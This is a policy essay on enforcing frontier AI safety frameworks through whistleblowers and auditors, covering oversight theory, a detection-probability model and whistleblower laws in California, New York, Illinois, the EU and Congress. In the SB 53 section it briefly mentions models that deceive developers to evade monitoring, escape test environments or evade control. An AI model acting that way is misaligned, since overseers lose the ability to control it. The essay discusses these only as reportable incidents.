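# Enforcing frontier AI safety rules through reports by insiders and auditors

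## How a safety rule is enforced when someone has to report the breach

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. California law defines them by computing power, covering any developer that has used more than 10^26 computing operations on a model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses performance instead, and includes any general-purpose system no more than a year behind the best.

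Many of these companies have published a safety framework, a document that sets out how the company will assess and limit severe risks from its models. Typically, the company tests a new model for dangerous abilities and promises to add safeguards before going further if the results cross a preset threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) includes Anthropic's framework as an example. In early 2025, that framework called for stricter safeguards once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain and use biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. That May, Anthropic applied those safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

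Frameworks began as voluntary promises. Lawmakers have since given them some legal force, notably in California, where the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. A developer commits a breach when it fails to do what the framework or the law requires, for example by skipping a test or misdescribing a result to the public.

### Why outsiders miss most breaches

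Company staff train the model on computers the company controls, run the safety tests and write the report that outsiders receive. Brundage and colleagues point out that most outside assessments of frontier AI rest on public information and public products, and that public information rarely shows the exact conditions of a test or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. Some developers give assessors more access, usually under private contracts, and can then influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Developers also use their own models internally, so a model can do harm without ever going on sale, and nobody can check that internal use by testing the public product.

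Publishing everything would be a poor solution, because some details would help thieves or attackers and others would mean little to non-experts.

Suppose a company's framework requires staff to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons before anyone at the company uses it for daily work. A team behind schedule runs half the tests, and a manager signs the form anyway. The model works well, no customer comes to harm, and nobody outside the company has seen the model. The published summary reads the same as it would have if the team had run every test. Outsiders therefore see no sign of the breach, whereas people downstream of a factory that tips dye into a river can at least see the colour of the water.

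### Three ways a breach comes to light

An insider, an auditor or an embedded evaluator who knows about the skipped tests may report them. An insider is an employee or contractor who learned of the breach at work. An auditor is an outside body that checks the developer's conduct against its framework, a law or a standard. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside the company with access close to an employee's.

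The company may also self-report by disclosing the breach to an authority or to the public. Or the rule may provide for mandatory monitoring, which consists of inspections, compulsory records and other checks that go ahead whether or not anyone has complained. Enforcement is report-based when nothing happens until a person or body reports a breach.

A legislature that wants to know what a government agency is doing faces much the same choice. *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) describes three sources of information, each with a serious drawback. The legislature can watch the agency directly, but this takes a great deal of time and loses part of the benefit of delegating the work. It can ask the agency, which has the information but may prefer to withhold it. Listening to an informed third party takes little effort, but that party may have its own interests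 and may mislead the legislature.

All three drawbacks also apply to AI. An authority needs scarce specialists to inspect a frontier developer, the developer has commercial reasons to stay silent, and an insider can be mistaken or bear a grudge. Audits can combine monitoring and reporting. An annual audit required by law is a form of monitoring, but if the auditor then has to decide whether to tell the authority about a problem, enforcement again depends on a report.

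### Police patrols and fire alarms

The usual names for the two approaches come from McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*. In "police-patrol" oversight, legislators check a sample of agency activity for violations on their own initiative. In "fire-alarm" oversight, they give citizens, interest groups and the press ways to complain, such as a right to comment on draft regulations or to sue, and step in when a complaint arrives. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that the US Congress had chosen fire-alarm oversight, so its rare investigations of federal agencies did not show that it had lost control of them, contrary to what many scholars at the time thought.

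Knowt's *Congressional Oversight*, a set of study notes on the article, lists the reasons legislators would prefer alarms. Patrols take up hours examining agency conduct that may be harming nobody, which wins legislators no credit. A patrol also sees only a sample and so misses violations, whereas a violation that hurts an organised group will probably draw a complaint. With alarms, the burden of monitoring falls on the complainants and the courts. Since statutes often state their goals vaguely, a concrete complaint also helps to settle what counts as a violation.

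Two of these reasons, time and cost, concern the legislator's convenience, and they would explain why lawmakers choose alarms even if alarms caught fewer violations. Coverage is the only reason to think that alarms catch more, and it applies poorly to frontier AI because it assumes that a victim will notice the violation. The skipped tests in the invented case have no victim yet and may never have one, so only people who work at the company or have been let inside can raise an alarm.

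The other standard complaint about fire-alarm oversight is that it comes too late. Kamarck (2016), in *Congressional Oversight*, describes it as what happens once something has gone badly wrong and made the news, and argues that Congress lacks the will and the capacity to find problems before they become crises. If every report came after the harm, this would nearly disqualify the approach for rules meant to prevent catastrophes. But some reports can come earlier, such as when an engineer reports a skipped test. The timing depends largely on the trigger, which is the event or belief that entitles or obliges someone to report. Reports can come before any harm if the law accepts a breach of the framework as a trigger, but not if it requires an injury.

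### The four links between a breach and a response

A report has to get through a chain before it does any good. Someone must see the breach. That person must recognise it as a breach, then decide to report it, and the recipient must act. Each step has a probability that is conditional on the steps before it, so the chance of getting from one end to the other is the product of all four:

P(action) = P(seen) × P(recognised, if seen) × P(reported, if recognised) × P(acted on, if reported)

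The following figures are illustrative; nobody has measured them for AI companies. Suppose the four probabilities are 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.5. Their product is 0.0945, so about 9% of breaches lead to action. Out of 1,000 breaches, somebody sees 900, recognises 630 and reports 189, and the recipient acts on about 95. The detection rate, the share of all breaches that a method brings to light, is about 19%.

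People tend to overestimate the chance that a breach is penalized because none of the four probabilities behind it looks alarmingly low on its own. To deter a company that cares only about money and expects a penalty in 9% of cases, the penalty would have to be more than about 11 times the gain from the breach.

The table shows what happens to the 9% when one link improves and the other three stay put.

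| Link | Starting value | Result if the link rises by 0.1 | Result if the link becomes certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone sees the breach | 0.9 | 10.5% | 10.5% |
| That person recognises it | 0.7 | 10.8% | 13.5% |
| That person reports it | 0.3 | 12.6% | 31.5% |
| The recipient acts | 0.5 | 11.3% | 18.9% |

Improving a link by a fixed amount raises the total most when that link is the weakest. Adding 0.1 to any link raises the total by 0.1 times the product of the other three, and that product is largest when the link left out is the smallest. With these numbers, the link to work on is the decision to report, and perfect visibility inside the company would barely help. Proportional improvements, however, have the same effect on every link, since raising any one by a tenth of its own value raises the total by a tenth. So a reformer also has to ask which link is easiest to improve, which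 this calculation doesn't show.

Breaches at a large company usually have more than one witness, which can make a report much more likely. Suppose the chance that a breach is visible to a team of five is still 0.9, and each member independently has a 0.21 chance (0.7 × 0.3) of both recognising and reporting it. The chance that at least one member reports a visible breach is then 1 − 0.79^5, or about 69%, and the total rises to 31%, almost the same as with a single witness who was certain to report. This increase depends on the members acting independently. Five people who answer to the same manager and fear the same consequences will tend to keep quiet together, and the total then falls back towards 9%.

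The probability that someone recognises a breach may be lower than 0.7, because frameworks leave so much to judgement. Two competent testers could disagree about whether a model can "significantly" help a novice build a weapon. An engineer may therefore suspect that the company has crossed its own threshold without knowing whether it has.

The last link depends on whether the recipient believes the report, and the theory on this is fairly developed. Lupia and McCubbins modelled a legislator who must accept or reject an agency's proposal after hearing from an informed party, who may be lying. A verifier reveals the truth with probability *v*, and a liar who is caught incurs a penalty *t*, so the expected penalty for a lie is *t* × *v*. The legislator can then rule out any lie that would benefit the teller by less than this. Three other conditions also help: the informed party wants what the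 legislator wants, someone has taken a visible action that required a sacrifice, or verification is likely in itself. Normally no single one of the four conditions is necessary, but if all are absent, the legislator learns nothing from the informed party. By this reasoning, an insider who risks a career to make a report has some claim to be believed, and an authority that can demand test records has more reason to listen than one that can only weigh one person's word against another's.

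Later work is warier of the people who raise alarms. Cameron and Gordon (2021), in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, call them sentinels and review the problems that arise when they have a stake in the outcome. An agency's clients complain when it wrongly refuses them a benefit but not when it wrongly grants one, so their complaints reveal only one kind of error. A sentinel with extreme views may raise the alarm over marginal cases until the recipient stops listening. Members of Congress also respond selectively to alarms, as Bellodi showed in *Fire Alarms and the Congressional Control of the Bureaucracy* using data on 13 million public comments on proposed regulations.

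Crying wolf shows that changing one link can change another. Suppose a reward scheme doubles the reporting rate from 0.3 to 0.6, but the extra reports are so weak and numerous that the authority acts on only a quarter of all reports instead of half. The total is still 0.0945.

### "Trust but verify"

Lawmakers have relied on disclosure and reporting despite all these ways to fail, and much of the reasoning comes from a report by Bommasani and colleagues. Governor Gavin Newsom of California requested the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed an earlier frontier AI bill, and it was published in June 2025. It set out principles under the motto "trust but verify" but endorsed no particular legislation.

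The case for trust starts with the fact that frontier developers know the most about what their models can do and how they might fail. Governments know less and face what the report, borrowing from an international scientific assessment of AI safety, calls an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early on thin evidence may impose useless rules, and one that waits for good evidence may act too late. Requiring companies to publish what they know provides some of the missing evidence, and the state doesn't have to write detailed technical rules for a technology that may have changed by the next legislative session.

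The case for verification comes from industries that knew their products were harmful and did not say so. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, but from 1954 they paid for public statements stressing uncertainty. ExxonMobil's researchers projected global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, but the company kept describing such projections as speculative. Bommasani and colleagues say they do not attribute the same motives to AI companies. They argue that a company with money at stake and sole possession of the evidence can distort what everyone else believes, even when it has a duty to disclose.

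The recommended means of verification are third-party assessment, whistleblower protection, and a system for reporting harms that appear after a model's release. Third-party assessment adds people who can see and recognise a breach, while whistleblower protection is meant to make insiders more willing to report one. None of these measures ensures that anyone actively looks for breaches unless a law also requires it.

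*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) presents SB 53 as this approach written into law. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies gain the power to check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. Verification is the less finished part. According to the paper, California still has to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem and make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Auditors cannot yet fill the gap alone. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of audit, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level. In January 2026 they judged that the top two levels were not yet technically or organisationally feasible, so an authority that suspects concealment relies heavily on somebody inside the company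 who is willing to talk.

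## Which breaches can be reported, and who is protected in reporting them

An employee who reports a breach at an AI company in California relies on two laws. The older one, section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code, applies to every industry. According to the text in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Labor Code § 1102.5* (2026), an employer may not stop an employee from telling a government agency, a superior or a colleague with power to investigate about a suspected violation of a statute or regulation. The section also forbids retaliation. It does not protect an employee who reports something dangerous but legal. This was a large gap until 2026, because a frontier developer that skipped a promised safety test had usually broken no law.

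SB 53, the newer law, made several kinds of conduct by frontier developers illegal, so reports of that conduct now fall under section 1102.5. It also created a separate protection for some employees who report a danger when no law has been broken.

### What SB 53 makes reportable

The breach most directly relevant to safety testing is a developer's failure to follow its own framework. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to write, publish and comply with a framework. It must describe, among other topics, how the company sets its danger thresholds, what safeguards it applies when a model crosses one, how it guards unreleased models against theft and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. A company that doesn't follow its framework breaks state law. Smaller frontier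 developers have no such duty, so their employees can't report a broken promise on this ground.

Employees can also report false statements. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, and a large frontier developer may not make one about its compliance with its framework. Statements that the company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that employees previously had no protection for correcting a company's account of its own framework, and that they now have it only if they go to the authorities, not the public.

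Employees can also report that their company has hidden an accident. A frontier developer must tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, and must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the definition is narrow. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers produced by training that make up the model) and loss of control over a model count only if they result in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts once it has happened. An incident can count before any harm occurs only if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. If a model escaped from its test environment without deceiving anyone and nobody got hurt, this rule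 would not require the company to report it, so an employee could not report the company's silence as a violation.

The last trigger requires no violation at all. It is a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" that results from a "catastrophic risk", which the legislature defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident also has to be of a listed kind:

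- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- with no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

Risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere don't count, nor do risks from lawful activity of the federal government.

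An employee has to work through this definition before deciding whether it is safe to speak. The Institute for Law & AI expects the difficulty to deter people, since the risks are new and nobody can say with much confidence how many people a given model might hurt. Taken literally, the threshold is 51 people, and hundreds of deaths in separate accidents may not meet it because they don't arise from a single incident. The definition also excludes any cyberattack that a human directs, however much damage it does. The institute's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* notes that an earlier draft of the bill did not cover a model that gives terrorists excellent advice on conventional explosives, and the enacted list doesn't cover it either.

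### Employees and "covered employees"

SB 53 protects employees who report a catastrophic risk only if they are "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees can still report violations because SB 53 expressly leaves section 1102.5 in place for them.

Until a court rules, it will be unclear how many people count as covered employees. The narrowest reading that the Institute for Law & AI considers includes only safety team members who work on catastrophic risks. The broadest includes anyone with some responsibility for information security, which could be a substantial share of a frontier developer's staff. An inconsistency in the drafting supports the broad reading. The California Legislature defined "critical safety incident" twice, once for the company's duty to report and once for whistleblowing,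 and only the whistleblowing definition includes a theft of weights that causes no harm beyond loss of property. An engineer who guards the weights therefore has a fair claim to be a covered employee, even though the company might never have to report the theft.

The argument for limiting the group is that safety staff are the best judges of such risks, so their reports will be better informed. But the limit also leaves fewer protected witnesses. In the earlier illustrative example, each of five team members had a 21% chance of recognising and reporting a visible problem, which gave a 69% chance that at least one would. If only two of the five are covered employees and the other three never report dangers that break no law, the chance that someone reports such a danger drops to about 38%.

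Neither law protects contractors. This is a strange omission, because the industry often uses them for safety evaluations and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). The earlier draft of the California law covered contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers, a scope that the Institute for Law & AI thought close to ideal. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments narrowed who was eligible for protection. The final law does cover smaller disasters than the draft, which set the casualty threshold at 100.

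### Honest belief and reasonable belief

An employee reports in "good faith" if they honestly believe what they report. They have "reasonable cause" if they honestly believe it and the facts they know are enough for a reasonable person to believe it too. Section 1102.5 and SB 53's protection against retaliation both require reasonable cause.

California's section 1102.5 protects employees who reasonably believe their employer broke the law, even if they are mistaken. The law firm Horvitz & Levy describes a case in which an employee misunderstood the law the employer had allegedly broken. The jury sided with the employee, the trial judge overrode the verdict because of the misunderstanding, and the appeal court reversed the judge because a reasonable belief was enough. The ruling is valuable for frontier AI because frameworks leave so much to judgement. An engineer who reads one more strictly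 than a court later does should still have protection.

SB 53 requires large developers to run an internal channel for anonymous reports from covered employees who believe in good faith that something is wrong, but it protects those employees from retaliation only if they meet a stricter test, reasonable cause. Suppose a safety researcher hears over lunch that another team skipped half its tests and reports it anonymously without having seen any records. The law allows the researcher to use the channel this way. But if the company works out who sent the report and fires the researcher, a court could decide that lunchtime gossip was not reasonable cause, and the researcher would have no claim under SB 53. The Institute for Law & AI, which identified the problem, thinks companies will often be able to work out who reported, and the law does not expressly forbid them from trying.

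### One skipped test, three witnesses

In the earlier example, a team at an invented company ran half of the biological-weapons tests that the framework requires, and a manager signed the form. In this version, the company is in California and earns more than $500 million a year, and three people find out what happened: an independent contractor who helped build the tests, a product engineer who works on the company's chatbot, and a safety researcher on the team that was supposed to run the tests.

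The product engineer can report the skipped tests as a violation of SB 53, because the company failed to comply with its framework. The report can go to the state Attorney General, the Office of Emergency Services or any other government agency, to a superior, or to a colleague with authority to investigate. If the company retaliates, the engineer can sue under section 1102.5. That section would not protect a report to a newspaper. The engineer's position also depends heavily on the framework's wording. If the company had promised only to test "as appropriate", there might be no violation to report, however worried the engineer was.

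The safety researcher can do all of this and is almost certainly a covered employee, who can also report the danger itself to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a superior. A vague framework is therefore less of an obstacle. But this extra right is less useful here because nobody ran the tests that would have shown whether the model was dangerous, so the researcher may have little evidence of a "specific and substantial danger". A colleague who had run the tests and seen alarming results would have a much stronger case. Under this trigger, a company that avoids testing for danger is therefore less exposed to protected reports than one that finds a danger and carries on.

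The contractor may know more than either of them and has the least protection. Neither law stops the company from ending the contract. A contractor who works full-time for one company on a long contract could argue in court that they are effectively an employee. The Institute for Law & AI considers this possible, but few people would want to risk their income on it. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, the Institute explains, nobody is liable for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. The contractor can therefore describe the skipped tests to the Attorney General in confidence without being liable for revealing trade secrets.

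If the same company earned $400 million, the framework duty would not apply and skipping the tests would break no law. The engineer would have nothing to report unless the company had also made a false statement about its risks. Employees may not know whether their employer legally counts as a frontier developer, because companies seldom publish how much computing power they have used. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI counted only two companies publicly known to be above the computing threshold, xAI and OpenAI.

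### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York dropped the whistleblower protections from its own frontier AI law. The bill still contained them in May 2025, according to Whistleblower Network News' *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* (2025). The law takes effect in January 2027, and the section list in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) has no heading for them. The state had meanwhile amended the act to bring it closer to California's SB 53, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes.

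Workers in New York may nonetheless be better protected than those in California, because New York's general whistleblower law is broader. The Institute for Law & AI points out that it covers contractors and protects reports of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety even when no law has been broken, and that a serious threat to one person can be enough. The contractor in the example would be much safer reporting in New York than in California.

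Illinois copied California's approach more closely. The governor signed its law in July 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers the same employees and uses the same threshold of 50 people or $1 billion and the same reasonable-cause test. It adds one reportable breach, a large developer's failure to have an independent audit each year.

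The whistleblower section in Illinois starts in 2027, but the duties to comply with a framework and to commission audits begin only in January 2028. For the first year, skipping a test does not breach the framework duty, so an employee who learns of a skipped test cannot report it as such a breach. The ban on false statements is not delayed, so the employee could apparently still report a company that claimed to have run the test.

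As in New York, the general law matters more for most staff. The Illinois General Assembly kept the Illinois Whistleblower Act in force alongside the new law. The Act protects any employee who has a "good faith belief" that an employer's activity poses a "substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety", as quoted by the Institute for Law & AI. It sets no casualty threshold and lists no mechanisms, and the belief only has to be honest, so a product engineer in Chicago can report dangers that one in San Francisco can't.

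From August 2026, Article 87 of the EU's AI Act applies the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to reports of breaches of the Act's duties. The directive covers an unusually wide range of people, including contractors, job applicants, volunteers, shareholders and the staff of suppliers. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation because of the report. To be protected, the person reporting must have reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true.

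The directive gives no general right to report danger. Reports must concern a breach of EU law, although this includes conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without technically breaking it. But the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. Skipping the tests might well have breached that duty, whatever the company's framework required. All three witnesses could report the skipped tests if they worked in the EU. It is much less certain whether someone employed in California could use the directive against a Californian employer.

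### The federal bill

No general federal statute protects private-sector employees who report dangers from AI. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a Senate bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats, would do so. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), it would cover current and former employees and independent contractors of AI companies who report something they reasonably believe to be an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". A vulnerability is, roughly, a security lapse that could let hackers or a foreign power take the technology. A violation can be a breach of federal law connected with AI, or a company's failure to "appropriately respond" when its AI threatens the public in some specific way.

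The dispute over the bill's reach is largely about the word "appropriately", which is deliberately broad. The breadth is useful because an employee would not have to count potential victims or fit the danger into a list, and a company could not limit what is reportable by weakening its framework. But the word sets no standard for a proper response. Engineers at frontier developers often disagree about whether a safeguard is good enough, and an employer could fairly ask whether losing any such argument would entitle an engineer to make a protected report. The company would presumably cite its framework as evidence that it had responded appropriately, so the rules it wrote for itself could again affect what counts as a breach. Requiring a reasonable belief would exclude the weakest claims, but courts would need several cases to settle the rest, and the first whistleblowers would have to report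 without knowing whether they were protected.

Even this wording might not cover the skipped tests. Skipping them breaches California law but not federal law, so the witness would have to argue that the company failed to respond to a specific danger, even though it never ran the tests that might have revealed one.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups wrote in support of the bill to the chairman of the Senate committee with jurisdiction over it. In late September 2026, Senator Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. On 5 November, Legal 500 still described it as pending.

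Another federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, could change these rules. Introduced by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan in July 2026, it would require large developers to publish safety frameworks and undergo audits, and would displace state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting. The Canary Institute's *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* (2026) found that the bill dropped the industry-wide whistleblower protections in its discussion draft. It also found that three of the bill's four kinds of critical safety incident require no harm, so loss of control over a model would be reportable even if nobody got hurt. As of September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

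In California, an employee who told the new federal office that the company had broken the new federal rules would have protection under state law, because section 1102.5 covers reports of violations of federal as well as state statutes. The Canary Institute's conclusion that an employee could report to the office but could not keep the job afterwards is therefore too pessimistic for California. SB 53's separate right to report catastrophic risk might not survive, depending on how courts read the displacement clause.

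The table shows how these laws apply to the three witnesses. "Violations" means breaches of law. Breaching the framework counts as a violation only where the law makes the framework binding.

| Law | Contractor | Product engineer | Safety researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, both laws | No protection | Violations | Violations and catastrophic risk |
| Illinois, from 2027 | No protection under the AI law | Violations and any substantial, specific danger | The same |
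| New York, general law | Violations and any substantial, specific danger | The same | The same |
| European Union | Breaches of the AI Act | The same | The same |
| Federal bill, if passed | Federal violations, security lapses and poor responses to danger | The same | The same |

### Rules that developers write for themselves

Much of what an ordinary employee can report in California depends on the safety framework that their employer wrote. SB 53 lists the topics that a framework must cover but sets no minimum standard for any of them. A company could set its danger thresholds so high that no model crosses them, or fill the framework with promises to act "where appropriate", which would leave staff with no clear breach to report.

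A large developer can also change its framework. SB 53 requires it to publish the new version of any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The company doesn't need the state's approval and doesn't have to announce the change in advance. Suppose it drops the biological tests from its framework on 1 March, skips them on 5 March and publishes the new version on 30 March. An engineer who complains to the Attorney General on 10 March is relying on the only public version, so the engineer probably has reasonable cause and keeps the protection. But the Attorney General may find no breach, because SB 53 does not settle whether a change takes effect before the company publishes it. If the company had skipped the tests in February, when the old version was plainly in force, the later change should not excuse it.

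The other triggers are harder for a company to remove by editing its framework. If a company tells the public that it ran a test when it didn't, the statement is false whether or not the framework still required the test. Amending the framework also doesn't remove a catastrophic risk, although in California only covered employees can report one.

There is still a decent case for letting companies write the rules. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) makes the familiar argument that detailed rules would soon be out of date. A company's own protocol can also be far more specific than legislation, which makes a breach easier for an engineer to recognise. And a company that weakens its framework must publicly explain why, so its reputation suffers at least somewhat. Lawmakers seem persuaded. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of a consensus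 on published safety frameworks and lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts alongside the three state laws, so more laws are likely to have the same weakness.

One possible fix is to protect reports about a breach of any company policy, even one that isn't in the published framework. A framework might commit the company only to "test for biological risk", while an internal plan lists 12 specific tests. A team that runs only six of them has broken the internal plan but arguably kept the public commitment. Staff know these plans well, and noticing that someone ignored one takes much less judgement than estimating whether a model could kill more than 50 people. The March 2025 draft of the report by Bommasani and colleagues leaned towards this approach in its discussion of conduct that endangers the public and violates company policy but breaks no law.

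Bullock and Arnold (2025), two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI writing in their own names, objected to the draft in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models*. They read it as suggesting that whistleblowers should be protected only if the dangerous conduct also violated a company policy. They argued that this would punish companies for having good policies, because employees would have many grounds for reporting a developer with strict internal rules and none for reporting a developer without any, so it would make commercial sense to write down as little as possible. They noted that existing laws instead base protection on how serious and how likely the danger is. Federal employees, for instance, are protected if they reasonably believe that they are disclosing a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety".

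They argued against making a policy breach a necessary condition for protection, but not against protecting reports of breaches in addition to reports of danger. Their objection is much weaker against this broader protection, because a company gains little by deleting a policy if its staff can report the underlying danger anyway. Some incentive to delete policies would remain, since every extra policy is one more that the company could breach. A sensible version would also have to cover only safety policies, so that the authorities don't spend their time on breaches of unrelated ones, such as travel rules.

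The same reasoning counts against SB 53 as it stands. A large developer chooses how strict its framework is and then faces penalties for breaching it, so it already has a reason to promise less. A right to report danger regardless of what the framework contains would counter that incentive. The California Legislature adopted almost the exact phrase that Bullock and Arnold recommended, "specific and substantial danger", but tied it to catastrophic risk and limited it to covered employees. Dropping both limits, as New York's general law does, would protect more witnesses and make a weak framework less useful to the company that wrote it. The main drawback is that more people could disclose trade secrets in the name of safety. To address this, the Institute for Law & AI suggests protecting only reports made to a designated government office that can keep them secure.

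## Why insiders report or stay silent

The safety researcher in the earlier example knows that the team skipped half of its biological-weapons tests, and California law protects a report about it. The researcher may still say nothing, because reporting can seriously harm the person who does it, most of the benefit goes to other people, and the report may change nothing.

The choice can be written as an inequality. Let *a* be the chance that a report leads to action, *B* the value the insider places on that action, and *M* the value of having done the right thing whatever happens next. Let *r* be the chance of retaliation and *L* the loss it would cause. An insider who weighs these up will report if

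a × B + M > r × L

This calculation helps sort the proposals for reform, although few people would actually do it. Compensation reduces *L*, and penalties for retaliation are meant to reduce *r*. A cash reward adds to the left-hand side, and a competent authority raises *a*.

### What an insider stands to lose

Pay at frontier developers is high, and much of it comes as company stock. The median engineer at Anthropic receives about $557,000 a year in total pay, 44% to 57% of it in equity, according to self-reported data cited in *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026). Stock vests over several years and staff can sell it only at certain times, so an employee may have several years' salary tied up in the company. If the researcher earns the median, sees a 25% chance of dismissal and expects dismissal to cost two years' pay, the expected loss is about $279,000.

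Some employees who report risk more than their income. Many engineers in the United States hold visas sponsored by their employer and may have to leave the country if they are dismissed. The industry is also small. The Institute for Law & AI points out that couples in the San Francisco Bay Area often both work in AI, and that SB 53 does not protect a whistleblower's relatives.

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines what happened to whistleblowers in 30 cases drawn at random from public lists of notable cases. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, 20% to 30% lost their jobs unjustly, and 43% to 57% suffered harm to their careers. Speaking up helped the careers of 17% to 30%. The lower figure in each range includes only confirmed cases, and the upper figure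 adds cases where information is missing.

These figures probably overstate the danger to an ordinary employee, since a dismissal makes a case more likely to become famous. The sample also leaves out everyone who stayed silent, so it can't show how many people the danger deters. Of those who spoke up, at least 87% had a moral motive and at least a third also bore a grudge, so *M* in the inequality must often be large.

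The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *New AIWI Resource* covers six named whistleblowers in the technology industry, a smaller and even more selective sample. Three later founded organisations that work on AI accountability, and one still works for the company they criticised. Another, Lukasz Krupski, reported safety concerns at Tesla and won two legal cases and about £10,000, but remained unemployed.

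*The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) provides a stronger test of whether the cost matters, using changes in American states' unemployment benefits. More generous benefits reduce the loss from being fired but have little to do with how safe a workplace is. They led to more whistleblowing to the federal workplace safety agency. The effect should have the same direction at AI companies, but its size may differ because California has long capped its benefit at $450 a week, about 4% of what the median Anthropic engineer earns.

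### Whether anyone would act

Ganz and Koch say the primary deterrent to whistleblowing is the belief that nothing will happen in response. The 30 cases don't clearly support that ranking. Beri and Baker found this belief in at least 40% of them, fear of retaliation in at least 43% and social pressure in at least 47%, but the ranges for all three are wide. The three also interact, because someone who would risk a career to stop a disaster has much less reason to do so if they expect their report to be ignored.

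Evidence from AI companies comes mainly from a survey by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a Berlin non-profit that supports AI insiders. Its founder, Karl Koch, described the survey in *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an August 2025 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. The group sent a separate link for each company through its contacts, later added a public call, and collected no names or contact details. About half of respondents had low confidence in their ability to judge risks, and over 90% could not name an organisation that supports whistleblowers. Koch also said that 55% did not know about their employer's whistleblowing policy even though the employer claimed to have one.

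Ganz and Koch report in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that every respondent was "Not Confident At All" or "Not Very Confident" that the government would understand their concerns and act on them.

They give no sample size, which makes the result hard to weigh. A figure of 55% could come from as few as 11 people. If 11 randomly chosen employees all lacked confidence, up to 24% of all staff could still be confident, by the usual 95% standard. With 100 respondents, the limit would be 3%. The respondents were also not a random sample. People in touch with a whistleblowing charity may well be more worried than their colleagues, although the most frightened staff may have avoided the survey. Koch spoke before California passed SB 53 and before the EU's AI Office opened a whistleblowing channel, so confidence may since have risen.

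It is reasonable to conclude that distrust of government was common among the staff the AI Whistleblower Initiative reached, but not that it was universal in the industry. A newer survey by the Initiative and Coventry University should show more clearly who is answering. It includes questions that only someone who works at these companies could easily answer, and its organisers will check the replies for inconsistencies.

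The individual replies help explain the numbers. One employee quoted in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) thought an anonymous tip to a journalist might be the most effective way to raise an urgent concern, but would have preferred a more structured channel. Another respondent, in Koch's paraphrase, would not try to reach the government without knowing whom to contact. Saunders (2024), a former OpenAI engineer, asked a Senate committee for a clear point of contact as well as legal protection.

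### Do more witnesses help?

The earlier example of a five-person team assumed that witnesses decide independently. Under that assumption, if each of *n* people reports with probability *p*, the chance of at least one report is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A report can therefore be likely even when each witness is very reluctant, if there are enough of them. With *p* at 2%, the chance is about 10% for five witnesses and 64% for 50.

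This model's weakness is that *p* stays the same however many people know. An engineer who knows that 49 colleagues have seen the same thing may wait for one of them to take the risk. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) models a group in which one volunteer is enough and everyone would prefer that somebody else volunteer.

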